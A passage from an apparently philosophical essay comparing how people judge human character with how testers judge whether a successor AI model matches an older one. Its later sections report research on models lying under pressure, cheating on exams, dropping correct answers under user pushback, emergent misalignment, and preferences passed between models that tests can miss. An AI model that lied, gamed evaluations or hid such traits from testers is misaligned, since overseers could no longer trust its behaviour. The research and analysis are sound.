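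The best evidence that people judge character correctly is that their ratings predict behavior. Westra cites research on the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. People whom others rated high on honesty-humility divided the money more fairly. Similarly, *What is the moral person like?* (Pringle et al., 2024) found that people donated more in a laboratory game if both they and others rated their character highly. Sharing a small sum in a laboratory is very different from having a gambling debt and access to an unlocked safe. Still, the ratings predicted behavior that the raters hadn't seen, which is what the owner needs them to do.

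Westra's main target is the philosopher Christian Miller, who takes the middle position that people have stable traits, but morally mixed ones. For example, someone may reliably help when she feels guilty and reliably fail to help when she fears embarrassment. In his view, ordinary language has no names for mixed traits, so we wrongly call such people "compassionate" or "callous". Westra replies by comparing observers to doctors who know of only two viruses, while most of their patients have a third that produces some symptoms of each. Different doctors would keep giving the same patient different diagnoses. If Miller were right, observers should disagree about character in the same way, but they agree much more than that.

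The experiments behind Miller's view mostly measured whether people help strangers, and Westra notes that many of the samples were too small by today's standards. Most of us learn whether someone is compassionate by watching how they treat family, friends and coworkers, and Westra thinks the ordinary word describes conduct in those relationships. If "compassionate" means "compassionate toward the people around her", our judgments are more reliable and many may be true, but we can infer little from them about how she would treat a stranger. In the terms used for models, an observer who makes this narrower judgment is claiming sameness only on a stated range.

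### Telling lies from truth

People do much worse when they have to judge a stranger's honesty on the spot. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell whether other people were lying. In a typical study, each judge saw or heard 16 messages, each from a different speaker and a little under a minute long. Usually half the messages were lies, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

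Practice doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports on a follow-up in which Bond and DePaulo found that individual judges differed little in ability and that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best judges scored around 75%, no higher than the luckiest guessers would have.

Judges may fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests both explanations in a series of meta-analyses, and reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. Better training could help judges who look for the wrong signs. But if a minute of speech contains few signs of dishonesty, no judge could do well from that minute alone, just as no tester can find a hidden difference between two models from inputs on which they agree.

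The main challenge to the 54% figure concerns the even split between lies and truths. The communication researcher Levine points out that judges do better on true statements than on lies, because they lean toward believing people. Their average accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of lies, so a result from one mixture can't be carried over to another. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

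Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and that judges are as accurate on truths and lies as they were in the studies. They will believe about 552 of the 900 true statements and about 52 of the 100 lies. That makes them right 600 times, or 60% of the time, compared with 54% in the studies. But someone who believed everything would be right 900 times. The judges' opinions also add very little information. A statement has a 90% chance of being true before they judge it, and a 91% chance if they believe it. Only about one in eight of the statements they call lies is a lie.

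Trusting people is therefore a good policy wherever most people tell the truth, even for someone who cannot recognize liars. People may feel that they are good at judging honesty because they trust nearly everyone, are usually right to do so, and credit their own judgment.

These studies don't show how well people know their friends, because Bond and DePaulo left out every study in which the judges and speakers had met before. They also left out aids such as polygraphs, and the judges couldn't check the facts, as the owner can. If the bookkeeper lies about a payment, the owner is more likely to find out from a bank statement than from the look on her face. The findings are mainly a reason to be less confident in someone after a job interview, and a much weaker reason after a year of accounts that add up.

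### Feeling that we understand people

People may also trust their judgments of one another because they think they understand how other people's minds work. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) argues that much of this understanding is an illusion. In each of the first three experiments, about 400 online participants rated how well they understood a decision, which was a parole decision, an assessment of a job applicant's video interview, or a diagnosis from a scan. Some participants read that a human expert made the decision, and others that an algorithm did. Half of the participants gave their rating straight away, while the other half first had to explain in detail how the expert or the algorithm reached the decision.

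| Who makes the decision | Average rating out of 7, given straight away | Average rating out of 7, given after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Scan-reading algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants thought they understood the humans much better until they tried to explain how the humans did it. Then most of that advantage disappeared, though a noticeable gap remained for the recruiter.

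Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and others that they find it very hard. Participants then rated their understanding before and after giving an explanation. Among those told it was easy, the rating fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was hard, the rating for the judge fell by 0.48, and the difference between judge and algorithm was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist no longer overestimated their understanding of the radiologist more than their understanding of the algorithm.

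So a defender of the untestability argument can't simply say that we understand people but not models. Much of our understanding of people is an illusion, at least for experts whose methods we know nothing about. These experiments cover only that case. But the illusion is about how people reach decisions, not what they will do. I can be badly wrong about why my neighbor repays her debts and still be right that she will. Someone who has lived with a person for years also has evidence that the participants in the experiments lacked.

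People who assume that others are like themselves can also judge them accurately. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, a survey of pairs who knew each other well, found that participants projected their own moral character onto the other person and still judged that person with reasonable accuracy. If most people in a group are about equally honest, those who assume that the others are about as honest as themselves will often be right.

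Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, suggests another reason for trusting human experts more than algorithms. Becoming a judge takes many years and a lot of competition, so people may trust judges because of their record rather than because they think they know how judges reason. Young adds that a solid record would justify trust in an algorithm too. This version of the parity objection depends on such a record and not on any illusion.

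### Where people have earned their confidence

People are probably best at judging character when they know someone well and are predicting how that person will usually behave in the kinds of situation they have already observed. Much of what we mean when we call a friend patient or a colleague reliable is a prediction of this kind, and to that extent the objector is right to trust everyday judgments of character.

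The objector's position is weaker for traits that people have a reason to hide. Informants agree much better about who overindulges than about who lies. The position is weakest for single acts in unfamiliar situations under pressure. Knowing someone for a long time or feeling that you understand them doesn't help much in those cases. Most families have misjudged someone they knew, so it isn't absurd for a defender to say that humans are hard to predict too.

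This separates cases that the parity objection treats alike. Suppose someone doubts whether a successor model will answer the bank's customers as politely as the old one, only because the number of tests is finite. The comparison with human judgment is then a fair reply. It offers little reassurance if they doubt whether the successor would stay honest when a lie would go undetected and gain a great deal, because people don't know this about most of their colleagues either. Employers often act as though they realize this, since they screen people for sensitive posts and have someone else check the books.

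The owner's original judgment, that the new bookkeeper is as honest as the old one, is harder to classify. It is quite likely to be true, but the owner may have reached it largely by knowing what bookkeepers are generally like, and only partly by knowing these two. Another result from Helzer and colleagues points in this direction. They compared people's profiles, meaning which of four traits each person was stronger or weaker in. Two informants' profiles of the same person correlated at 0.66 on average, but the correlation fell to 0.30 when the researchers subtracted the average person's profile. The informants saw something individual in the people they rated, but much of their agreement came from knowing what people in general are like.

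If nearly all job applicants are honest, even a poor judge of character can be right about nearly every new employee by assuming that each one is honest. The objector can still count these judgments as knowledge, because it is reasonable to rely on what is usually true of a group. But the judgments then depend on a good prior about people, and testers would need an equally good prior about models.

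## Test the reply that humans share an evolved nature

If the owner's trust in the new bookkeeper depends on a good prior about people, a defender of the untestability argument can try to explain why we have one. All humans descend from the same ancestors, have much the same kind of brain and want many of the same things. We can therefore learn more from a year of good conduct by a person than from the same record in a newly trained model, which might work in many different ways. If that is right, there is a relevant difference between people and models that the parity objection leaves out.

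In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), the philosopher Elliott Sober works out when common ancestry supports an inference like this. He writes about minds rather than character, but the problem has the same form.

### Why one's own case is not enough

When you touch a hot pan, you wince because it hurts. Suppose someone else touches the pan and winces. Sober asks only whether your own case gives you an additional reason to think that they feel pain too, and sets aside whether their wince is evidence of pain by itself. The owner could similarly ask whether the old bookkeeper's honesty adds anything to the evidence from the new one's own conduct.

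Sober argues that your own case, taken alone, adds no evidence about other people. It seems sensible to conclude from your own navel that other people have navels, but silly to conclude from your purple bow tie that they have purple bow ties. Both conclusions rest on a sample of one, and they differ because we already know something about how people come to have navels and bow ties.

Sober takes the general point from a dispute about ravens. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that a black raven supports "all ravens are black" as a matter of logic, unless we have special information to the contrary. The statistician I. J. Good replied that without background information nobody could say what the black raven shows, and that given some background information it is evidence against the claim. Suppose we know that a country with a million other birds has either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,001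 ravens, one of them white. We pick a bird at random and get a black raven. This result is about ten times as likely if the country has 1,001 ravens, so the black raven is evidence that a white one exists.

Sober thinks that whether your own mind is evidence about other minds depends on whether something connects them, not on the size of the sample, which philosophers used to complain was too small. He compares two urns full of colored balls. If nothing connects the urns, you could draw a thousand balls from the first and learn nothing about the second. If something does connect them, even one green ball from the first may be informative. A skeptic who says that your own case is worthless is therefore claiming that the urns are unconnected, and needs evidence for that like anyone else. Similarly, a developer's million clean results from the old model are a very large sample from one urn,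 and they are evidence about the new model only if something connects the two models.

### How common ancestry connects two individuals

Sober considers two individuals, Self and Other, who both show some behavior B. Self has M, a mental state that produces B. Sober asks whether Other also has M or instead has A, another inner mechanism that would produce B. For the bookkeepers, M could be honesty and A the fear of getting caught.

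Biologists often prefer the account of a family tree that requires the fewest changes. If the distant ancestors of Self and Other didn't show B, a single change can explain why both now have M, because a later common ancestor could have acquired M and passed it on. If Self has M and Other has A, at least two changes must have occurred. So the simpler hypothesis is that Other has M.

Sober doesn't value simplicity for its own sake. He thinks it matters here because it reflects a difference in probability:

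Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

The vertical bar means "given that". In words, it would be less surprising to find M in Self if Other has M than if Other has A, so finding M in Self favors the hypothesis that Other has it too. The inequality follows from three assumptions:

- Heritability: a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it.
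- Chance: none of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.
- Screening-off: once two lines of descent have split from their most recent common ancestor, they evolve independently.

Heritability in this sense is a weak requirement. A trait can be heritable even if most descendants lose it, as long as they are more likely to have it than they would be if their ancestor had lacked it.

Suppose, for example, that the common ancestor was equally likely to have had M or A, and that each descendant independently keeps the ancestor's state with probability 0.9. If Other has M, the ancestor had it with probability 0.9, so Self has M with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If Other has A, the probability that Self has M is only 0.18.

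But if each descendant keeps the ancestor's state with probability 0.55, the two probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495. The inequality still holds, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to support much confidence. In this simple model, the gap is (2k − 1)², where k is the probability of keeping the ancestor's state, so it shrinks quickly as k approaches one half.

The primatologist Frans de Waal used the parsimony argument to defend attributing human mental traits to other animals, and added that it is strongest for close relatives. Sober shows that this follows if a given change is equally likely in different branches of the evolutionary tree over the same period, because distant relatives have had more time to change.

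### Where the argument from ancestry stops

The argument works only if Self and Other inherited the behavior itself from a common ancestor. Biologists call some ants slave-making because they raid other nests and make the captured workers work for them. Ants and human slaveholders didn't inherit this behavior from a shared ancestor, so parsimony gives no reason to think they have similar motives. When a behavior has evolved twice, it takes no more changes for Other to have A than to have M.

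This makes the argument hard to apply to bookkeepers, since no early human kept accounts. The behavior would have to be more general, such as sharing food fairly or returning favors, and we would then need a reason to think that people who do those things also keep honest books.

A known difference in neural machinery also weakens the inference. Suppose one brain state produces B in Self and a different one produces it in Other. Other's brain state might be a second way of having M or a way of having A. Either way, the family tree has to include two changes, one for each brain state, so parsimony no longer favors M, and it doesn't favor A either.

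Common ancestry also doesn't show whether one relative has an extra trait. Sober's example is whether chimpanzees, like people, form beliefs about what others think. Until they do something that would require such beliefs, the hypothesis that they have this ability requires as many evolutionary changes as the hypothesis that they lack it. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee Minds*, also deny that biological parsimony can settle whether a chimpanzee's mind is as human as it seems. Similarly, common ancestry can't rule out that a colleague has the usual human motives plus a habit of figuring out when nobody is checking.

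Sober then turns to computers, which share no ancestors with us. We built them to produce certain behaviors, and that arguably gives us no reason to think the mechanisms behind those behaviors resemble ours. He would say much the same of intelligent life from another planet. This doesn't rule out attributing mental states to a computer or an alien, but we would have to do so from their behavior, without using our own case as evidence.

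This helps the defender less than it first seems to, because Sober is talking about inferences from people to computers, while a developer who replaces a model wants to infer something about one computer from another. That inference depends on what connects the two models, and family descent is only one of the common causes Sober mentions. Students of the same teacher may resemble each other through learning, and neighbors may both have the flu because it is going around their town.

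Learning also complicates his remark about computers. A language model learns its way of talking from human writing, which gives it a connection to people that a chess program of 2000 didn't have. But that connection may be a poor guide to what goes on inside the model, because very different mechanisms can learn to produce the same sentences.

### Stable and uniform, or fast-changing and diverse

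Hill uses evolution more directly, to answer Zerilli and colleagues' argument that we shouldn't demand more transparency from machines than from people. He grants that an AI system may be as transparent as a human judge, but objects that what remains hidden is worse in the AI's case.

Hill's most extreme example comes from writers who fear that an AI system could follow its instructions in a disastrous way, such as by turning the universe into paper clips. We know that no person will decide to do that, even if we know little about how people make decisions. Hill doesn't claim that the fear is justified, only that pointing out how opaque people are doesn't answer it. He makes the same point about discrimination, arguing that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an AI system may find new ways to discriminate and hide them better.

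He thinks the difference exists because the hidden processes in humans evolved slowly, in similar environments, and vary little from person to person. Developers produce AI systems quickly, from very different data and for different purposes.

Hill then imagines new kinds of humans that changed as fast as AI does, grew up in equally varied environments with equally varied starting instructions, and might be just as indifferent to what the rest of us care about. He says we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them. He adds that if there were only one kind of AI, which changed as slowly as we do and had proved as predictable over a long time, there might be no relevant difference between AI and people. He concludes that what matters is how far the hidden processes of a class of decision-makers are "stable, uniform, and safe".

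This is a good answer to the charge that demanding more evidence is mere prejudice in favor of humans, because the same demand would apply to humans if they varied enough. But this answer also makes the question empirical, and Hill doesn't measure how uniform either group is. His evidence about AI concerns the whole range of systems that people build. A bank that moves from one version of an assistant to the next is comparing only two systems, which may be far more alike than two picked at random.

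The argument also depends heavily on the word "safe". If everyone were equally ready to steal, people would be perfectly uniform, and the owner would know exactly what to expect from the new bookkeeper. Uniformity makes it easier to predict someone from the behavior of others, but it doesn't by itself make the prediction reassuring.

### Evolved cues

Shared evolution might help the observer too. Perhaps people evolved both signs of trustworthiness that are hard to fake and an ability to read them. Most people get nervous when they lie, for example, and struggle to act normally. A model on a video call could look just as relaxed as an honest person, but we would have no reason to expect it to have the same "tells". (Developers also train models to seem trustworthy, which is a separate problem.)

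Models plausibly lack our tells. The argument is weaker in claiming that people can read them in each other. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies barely beat guessing, so if we did evolve an ability to detect liars, it is weak, at least with strangers.

A stronger version of the argument relies on how human abilities go together, rather than on facial expressions or nerves. When a person passes the bar exam, we infer that they have many abilities the exam didn't test, such as following a client's story or noticing that a contract is missing a page. The inference is fairly safe because we have seen these abilities occur together in people. A model may pass the same exam without the other abilities we would expect in a person who passed.

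An image-recognition program that is usually good at recognizing dogs can mislabel one when the photograph has been altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. People are subject to optical illusions too, but mostly the same ones, so we know roughly what to look out for. The program's mistake may have more to do with how it processes images than with what it has learned about dogs, so it isn't clear how much this example tells us about a language model's honesty.

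### Honest and dishonest people share the same ancestors

The reply from evolution doesn't help distinguish honest people from dishonest ones. An honest bookkeeper and an embezzler have the same remote ancestors and the same kind of brain. Anything that follows from their shared humanity applies equally to both, so the owner can't use it to tell which of them has applied for the job.

Identical twins are the hardest case for the reply, because they have the same genes and usually the same parents, home and school. If shared origins guaranteed shared character, identical twins would have the same character. Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić (2017), in *Heritability of Personality*, combined the results of many family studies to calculate how closely relatives' personality scores correlate.

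A correlation also shows how much relatives differ. If scores have the same average and spread in both groups and follow a bell curve, the average gap between two relatives is √(1 − r) times the average gap between two people picked at random. The last column of the table gives this figure.

| Pair | Correlation (r) | Average gap, compared with two random people |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins who grew up together | 0.47 | 73% |
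| Identical twins who grew up apart | 0.45 | 74% |
| Fraternal twins who grew up together | 0.20 | 89% |
| Mother and child | 0.14 | 93% |
| Father and child | 0.13 | 93% |

So identical twins differ in personality almost three-quarters as much as strangers do. Growing up together seems to make little difference, though the figure for twins who grew up apart is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62). The correlations between parents and children are positive, as Sober's heritability assumption requires, but so small that knowing a mother's score would barely improve a guess about her child's.

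Part of the gap between twins is measurement error, since no questionnaire measures personality perfectly. In *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, a study of Norwegian twins, the five main personality scales had internal consistencies between 0.72 and 0.83. Internal consistency measures how well the answers to a scale's questions agree with each other, and roughly indicates how much of a score isn't noise. Dividing the twins' correlation of 0.47 by the average of the five, 0.77, raises it to 0.61 and lowers the gap to 62%. If anything, 0.61 is too high, because Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Nuanced HEXACO*, point out that this sort of correction tends to overshoot.

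Ratings from other people also help remove error. According to PsyPost's *Life satisfaction and personality share strong genetic roots, new findings reveal*, a study that combined self-reports with ratings by others found an average correlation of about 0.25 between parents and children. That was considerably higher than self-reports alone suggested, but still low.

Most of these scores measure traits such as sociability and anxiety, and twins might be more alike in moral character. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* offers some support for this. It reports correlations of 0.59 for cooperativeness and 0.52 for self-directedness across 423 pairs of identical twins. With a correlation of 0.59, the average gap in cooperativeness between twins would be 64% of the gap between strangers, before any correction for measurement error.

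Henry and colleagues analyzed single questions, rather than overall scores, from a questionnaire covering honesty-humility and five other broad traits, and corrected the results for error. For a typical question, genes accounted for 46% of the differences between people and growing up in the same home for almost none, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.46 between identical twins. When people answered a typical question twice, two years apart, the corrected correlation between their answers was 0.87. Someone's own answers from two years ago are therefore a much better guide to them than their identical twin's answers today, so even sharing every gene can't replace knowing the individual.

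However, it would be a mistake to conclude from the twin studies that human nature is useless for judging character. Correlations measure how people differ from the average, so they leave out whatever everyone has in common. Nearly everyone has two hands, and for that very reason a study of twins would find almost no variation in the number of hands to explain. Yet it is very safe to bet that a stranger has two. Bratko and colleagues make a related point when they say that heritability describes a population and not any individual in it. (Most of the populations studied have been Western, so the studies don't cover human nature as widely as the phrase suggests.)

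By the same logic, two unrelated people have a correlation of zero, so the owner can't use the old bookkeeper's honesty to predict how the new one compares with the average. Our shared nature lets the owner expect average honesty, but the owner needs other evidence to learn how the new bookkeeper differs from that average.

People can also differ in the same way that Sober's M and A differ. The Norwegian study reports that people's sensitivity to injustice rests on two separate heritable motives, one principled and one opportunistic. Two colleagues may both complain about an unfair bonus, one because he objects to unfairness and the other only because he lost out. Both motives are human, so common ancestry gives no reason to rule out either.

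### Whether a limited range is enough

A defender can reply that human nature limits the ways in which honest people and thieves can differ, even if it doesn't determine which a person will be. A bookkeeper might steal because of debts, resentment or a sick child. But no bookkeeper steals only on days when the third invoice is for exactly $417, and nobody would think to test for that. Models might have hidden differences that strange, so the defender says the limits of finite testing are more worrying for models than for people.

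This is the best version of the reply, and it can work even if a hidden difference is no less likely in people than in models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a bookkeeper has one weak spot, and that it is equally likely to be in any of 50 familiar kinds of situation. If the owner sees the bookkeeper behave well in 40 of them, the chance of a weak spot falls to about 2% by Bayes' theorem. Now suppose a model also has a 10% chance of one weak spot, but that it is equally likely to be in any of a million kinds of situation. Seeing the model behave well in 40 of them leaves the chance at almost exactly 10%.

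Real owners rarely see 40 kinds of situation out of 50. After only five, the chance of a weak spot falls from 10% to about 9%, and the situations the owner hasn't seen probably include the most tempting ones. But the owner knows what those situations are, and so can lock the safe, require two signatures on large payments and have an outsider check the books, which are precautions nobody can take against a weakness they haven't imagined.

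The answer depends on two things that evolutionary theory doesn't supply. The first is the list of familiar human weaknesses, which comes from long experience with employees. Developers could build a similar list for models, but they have had much less time, and a list from one model may not fit the next. The second is how varied the hidden differences between two particular models are. A million was only an illustration, and the number could be far smaller for a successor built from much the same materials as the old model.

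Sober's argument doesn't supply these figures either. His inequality shows which of two probabilities is larger, but not by how much, and a gap of one percentage point satisfies it as well as a gap of 64. It also doesn't give the prior probability that Other has M. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), a later summary of his views, Sober criticizes de Waal for concluding that the simpler hypothesis about chimpanzees is also the more probable one. It follows only that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, and that rise could be as small as from 1% to 2%. Even this conclusion depends on empirical assumptions, since other assumptions would favor separate causes over a common one.

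Sober also thinks that much of our confidence about other people's minds comes from observing their behavior, and that comparing them with ourselves only adds to it. Testers can observe a successor model's behavior too. If the reply from evolution succeeds, they still lack the extra confidence that comes from shared human nature, but nobody has measured how much confidence that adds.

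## Ask what two trained models have in common

A model and its successor are connected by how the developer made them. The developer may have fine-tuned both from the same base model. If it trained a new base, it probably reused much of the old training text and many of the old methods. It also aimed for the same character, using much the same written description.

Any of these could make the two models alike, but some common causes have very little effect. Every firm that advertises for a bookkeeper wants an honest one, but the advertisement doesn't make the applicants honest. Sober's inequality can't show how much a given connection makes two things alike. For models, researchers can find out by experiment, by making two that share one possible cause and differ in another.

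### A preference that travels through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through text that has nothing to do with it. They named this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, followed the same procedure:

1. Take a model and add an instruction such as "You love cats." This is the teacher.
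2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and throw away any answer that refers to the preference.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal more than it did before, although it has seen only numbers.

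This happened mainly when the teacher and the student came from the same base model, probably because the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training a copy of the same network to imitate those numbers also moves it toward the preference. In a different network, the numbers aren't linked to the preference in the same way. Blank and colleagues tested this with two language models, Qwen and OLMo. When they shifted OLMo's internal activity in the direction associated with a trait, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had produced with the same trait.

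In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of "the same model" the teacher and student need to share. They used Pythia, a family of small base models. Its developers trained some versions from the same random starting parameters with the text in a different order. Other versions supposedly had different starting parameters but turned out not to, so Tang and colleagues trained their own versions that did. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had learned from numbers produced without the preference.

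| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a shared base isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. The difference was smaller in the OLMo family, where the median rise was 9.6 points within the same model and 2.5 points between models with different starting parameters and different training text. Students with the same base as their teacher had no consistent advantage in a second kind of experiment, where they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text.

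Skills can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher model counted letters with 97.6% accuracy, and student models trained on its answers to unrelated requests. A student with the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

These results show that training on one model's output can change another model, and that this usually works best when the two are closely related. They don't directly compare two models that a developer trained separately toward the same character. But developers commonly train one model on another's output, and a developer who trains a successor this way has reason to expect some resemblance.

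However, the successor may share a fault that the old model's tests missed, in which case comparing the two will not reveal it. Inheritance can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may acquire a trait related to the teacher's, so a tester who looks only for the teacher's trait can miss the change.

A tester can ask the right question and still miss a trained preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student model that was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. During training, the student's instructions began "You are ChatGPT." When asked for its favorite animal under the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The figure was 0.9% when the instructions named Qwen instead, and 13.0% with no instructions. The original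 model's figure was 8.9%. A tester who used only the Qwen instructions would have concluded that the student liked wolves less than the original model did.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Tang and colleagues have since produced subliminal learning while adjusting all the parameters, so it isn't confined to LoRA, though it may still be fragile. A liking for wolves is also very different from honesty, so these experiments are better evidence of how models can come to resemble each other than of how alike two assistants will be in character.

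### How alike unrelated models are

*Strangers to Themselves* compares models that mostly don't share a base. Its twelve entries came from six developers. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were three of the most capable models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. In each of nine evaluations, the researchers measured how often each model showed a particular behavior in various situations, then correlated its rates with the average rates of the other models.

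If r is that correlation, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow, the share of the behavior that is specific to the model is

1 − (r/c)²

The share is 0 when the other models predict this model as well as anything could, and 1 when they don't predict it at all.

The average correlation was 0.89 for cheating in which a model picks an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. It was 0.73 for lying under pressure and 0.67 for abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. But it was −0.09 for an evaluation in which the model worked as an airline's customer service agent and users pushed it to break the airline's rules, so knowing what the other models did was no help there.

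The result for lying makes it easier to infer one model's honesty from another's. Even models from different companies tend to lie in the same situations, so a developer who knows where the old model lied has a good idea of where to test the new one. But as with people's personality scores, even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out a difference in level, so one model could still lie twice as often as the other in every situation.

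Both figures are also rough, because the lying test had only nine situations and the airline test only seven. The model-specific share is an upper limit, and it depends on which models are in the pool. The comparison is with an average of other models, mostly from other developers, so a model and its own successor could well be more alike than these figures suggest.

In one evaluation, some models couldn't be compared in this way because they never did anything wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each took no harmful action in 480 runs, 20 for each of 24 versions of scenarios that offered an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. The two models might be equally trustworthy, or they might differ in situations that the scenarios left out.

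### A hundred copies that differed in one place

In the classic demonstration of such a difference, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned an early language model, BERT, 100 times on the same examples. The task was to determine whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Every copy started with the same BERT parameters. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of a small component that turned BERT's output into one of the three answers.

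On the standard test of 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. Two models that were each right 84% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on at most 73%, so the copies shared many of their mistakes. On this test, the copies' common causes made them behave alike, as the objector hopes.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One group of questions swapped the subject and the object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." The copies' scores on these questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%, when guessing would have given 50%. Their scores were fairly close together on most other kinds of question in the test.

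Two rules apparently worked about equally well on the training examples. A copy could learn something about sentence structure, or it could learn to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies fall into these two groups, which researchers can also tell apart by examining their internals.

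So these models differed on a question a child could answer, even though they shared a base model, training examples and a training method. Nearly 10,000 tests failed to reveal the difference because they came from the same source as the training examples. But the difference was ordinary enough that someone who knew about language thought of it and wrote a test for it.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and later results are less dramatic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning models five times, changing only the random choices in training, and then scoring how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82, depending on those choices. Fine-tuning always raised the score well above the original model's, so the copies changed in the same direction by different amounts. *Assessing the Macro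 and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) also reports significant variation on standard language benchmarks, both in overall scores and in answers to individual questions.

There is little evidence about the largest models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that researchers rarely repeat the fine-tuning of large models with different random choices, because it costs so much. A developer usually trains only one successor, so it never learns how a second attempt would have turned out.

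### Narrow training with broad effects

A successor normally differs from the old model in much more than the order of its training examples. The developer will have added training data, and even a narrow addition can have broad effects. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and its cause is still disputed.

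*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three narrowly fine-tuned models, one each in medicine, finance and sports. The researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside those subjects, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sports model.

A defender of the untestability argument can fairly say that a shared base model offers little protection if a narrow set of examples can do this. But tests can find this difference. If 26.8% of a model's answers are misaligned, ten independent answers will include at least one misaligned one 96% of the time. Anyone who asked the medical model a few questions outside medicine would have noticed the misalignment.

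The three models also went wrong in similar ways. The researchers paired each of 50 misaligned answers from the medical model with a good answer, then checked whether fine-tuning had made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. It had for all 50 pairs in the finance model and for 49 in the sports model, though neither had trained on medical advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. So what a model was like beforehand seems to have some influence on how it goes wrong. That influence has limits, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which different fine-tunes were misaligned in qualitatively different ways.

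Emergent misalignment is therefore a reason to expect additional differences between a model and its successor, but a varied set of tests would reveal most of them. The wolf-loving student and the 100 copies of BERT are better evidence of differences that tests miss.

### A calculation with three hypotheses

This distinction matters a great deal once the tests come back clean. Suppose that a tester compares two people, or two models, and considers three hypotheses about their honesty:

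- Same: they are alike in every situation that matters.
- Visible difference: they differ in a way that shows up in 1% of the tests.
- Hidden difference: they differ in a way that never shows up in these tests, but would show up elsewhere.

The tester also needs priors, and the ones used here are invented. For two people, the priors are 0.80 for "same", 0.19 for a visible difference and 0.01 for a hidden one. For two models, they are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

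Now 500 independent tests all come back clean. This was certain to happen if the two are the same, and equally certain if the difference is hidden. If the difference is visible, the probability of 500 clean tests is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply each prior by the probability of the clean tests under that hypothesis, then divide by the total. For two models, the probability of a hidden difference is

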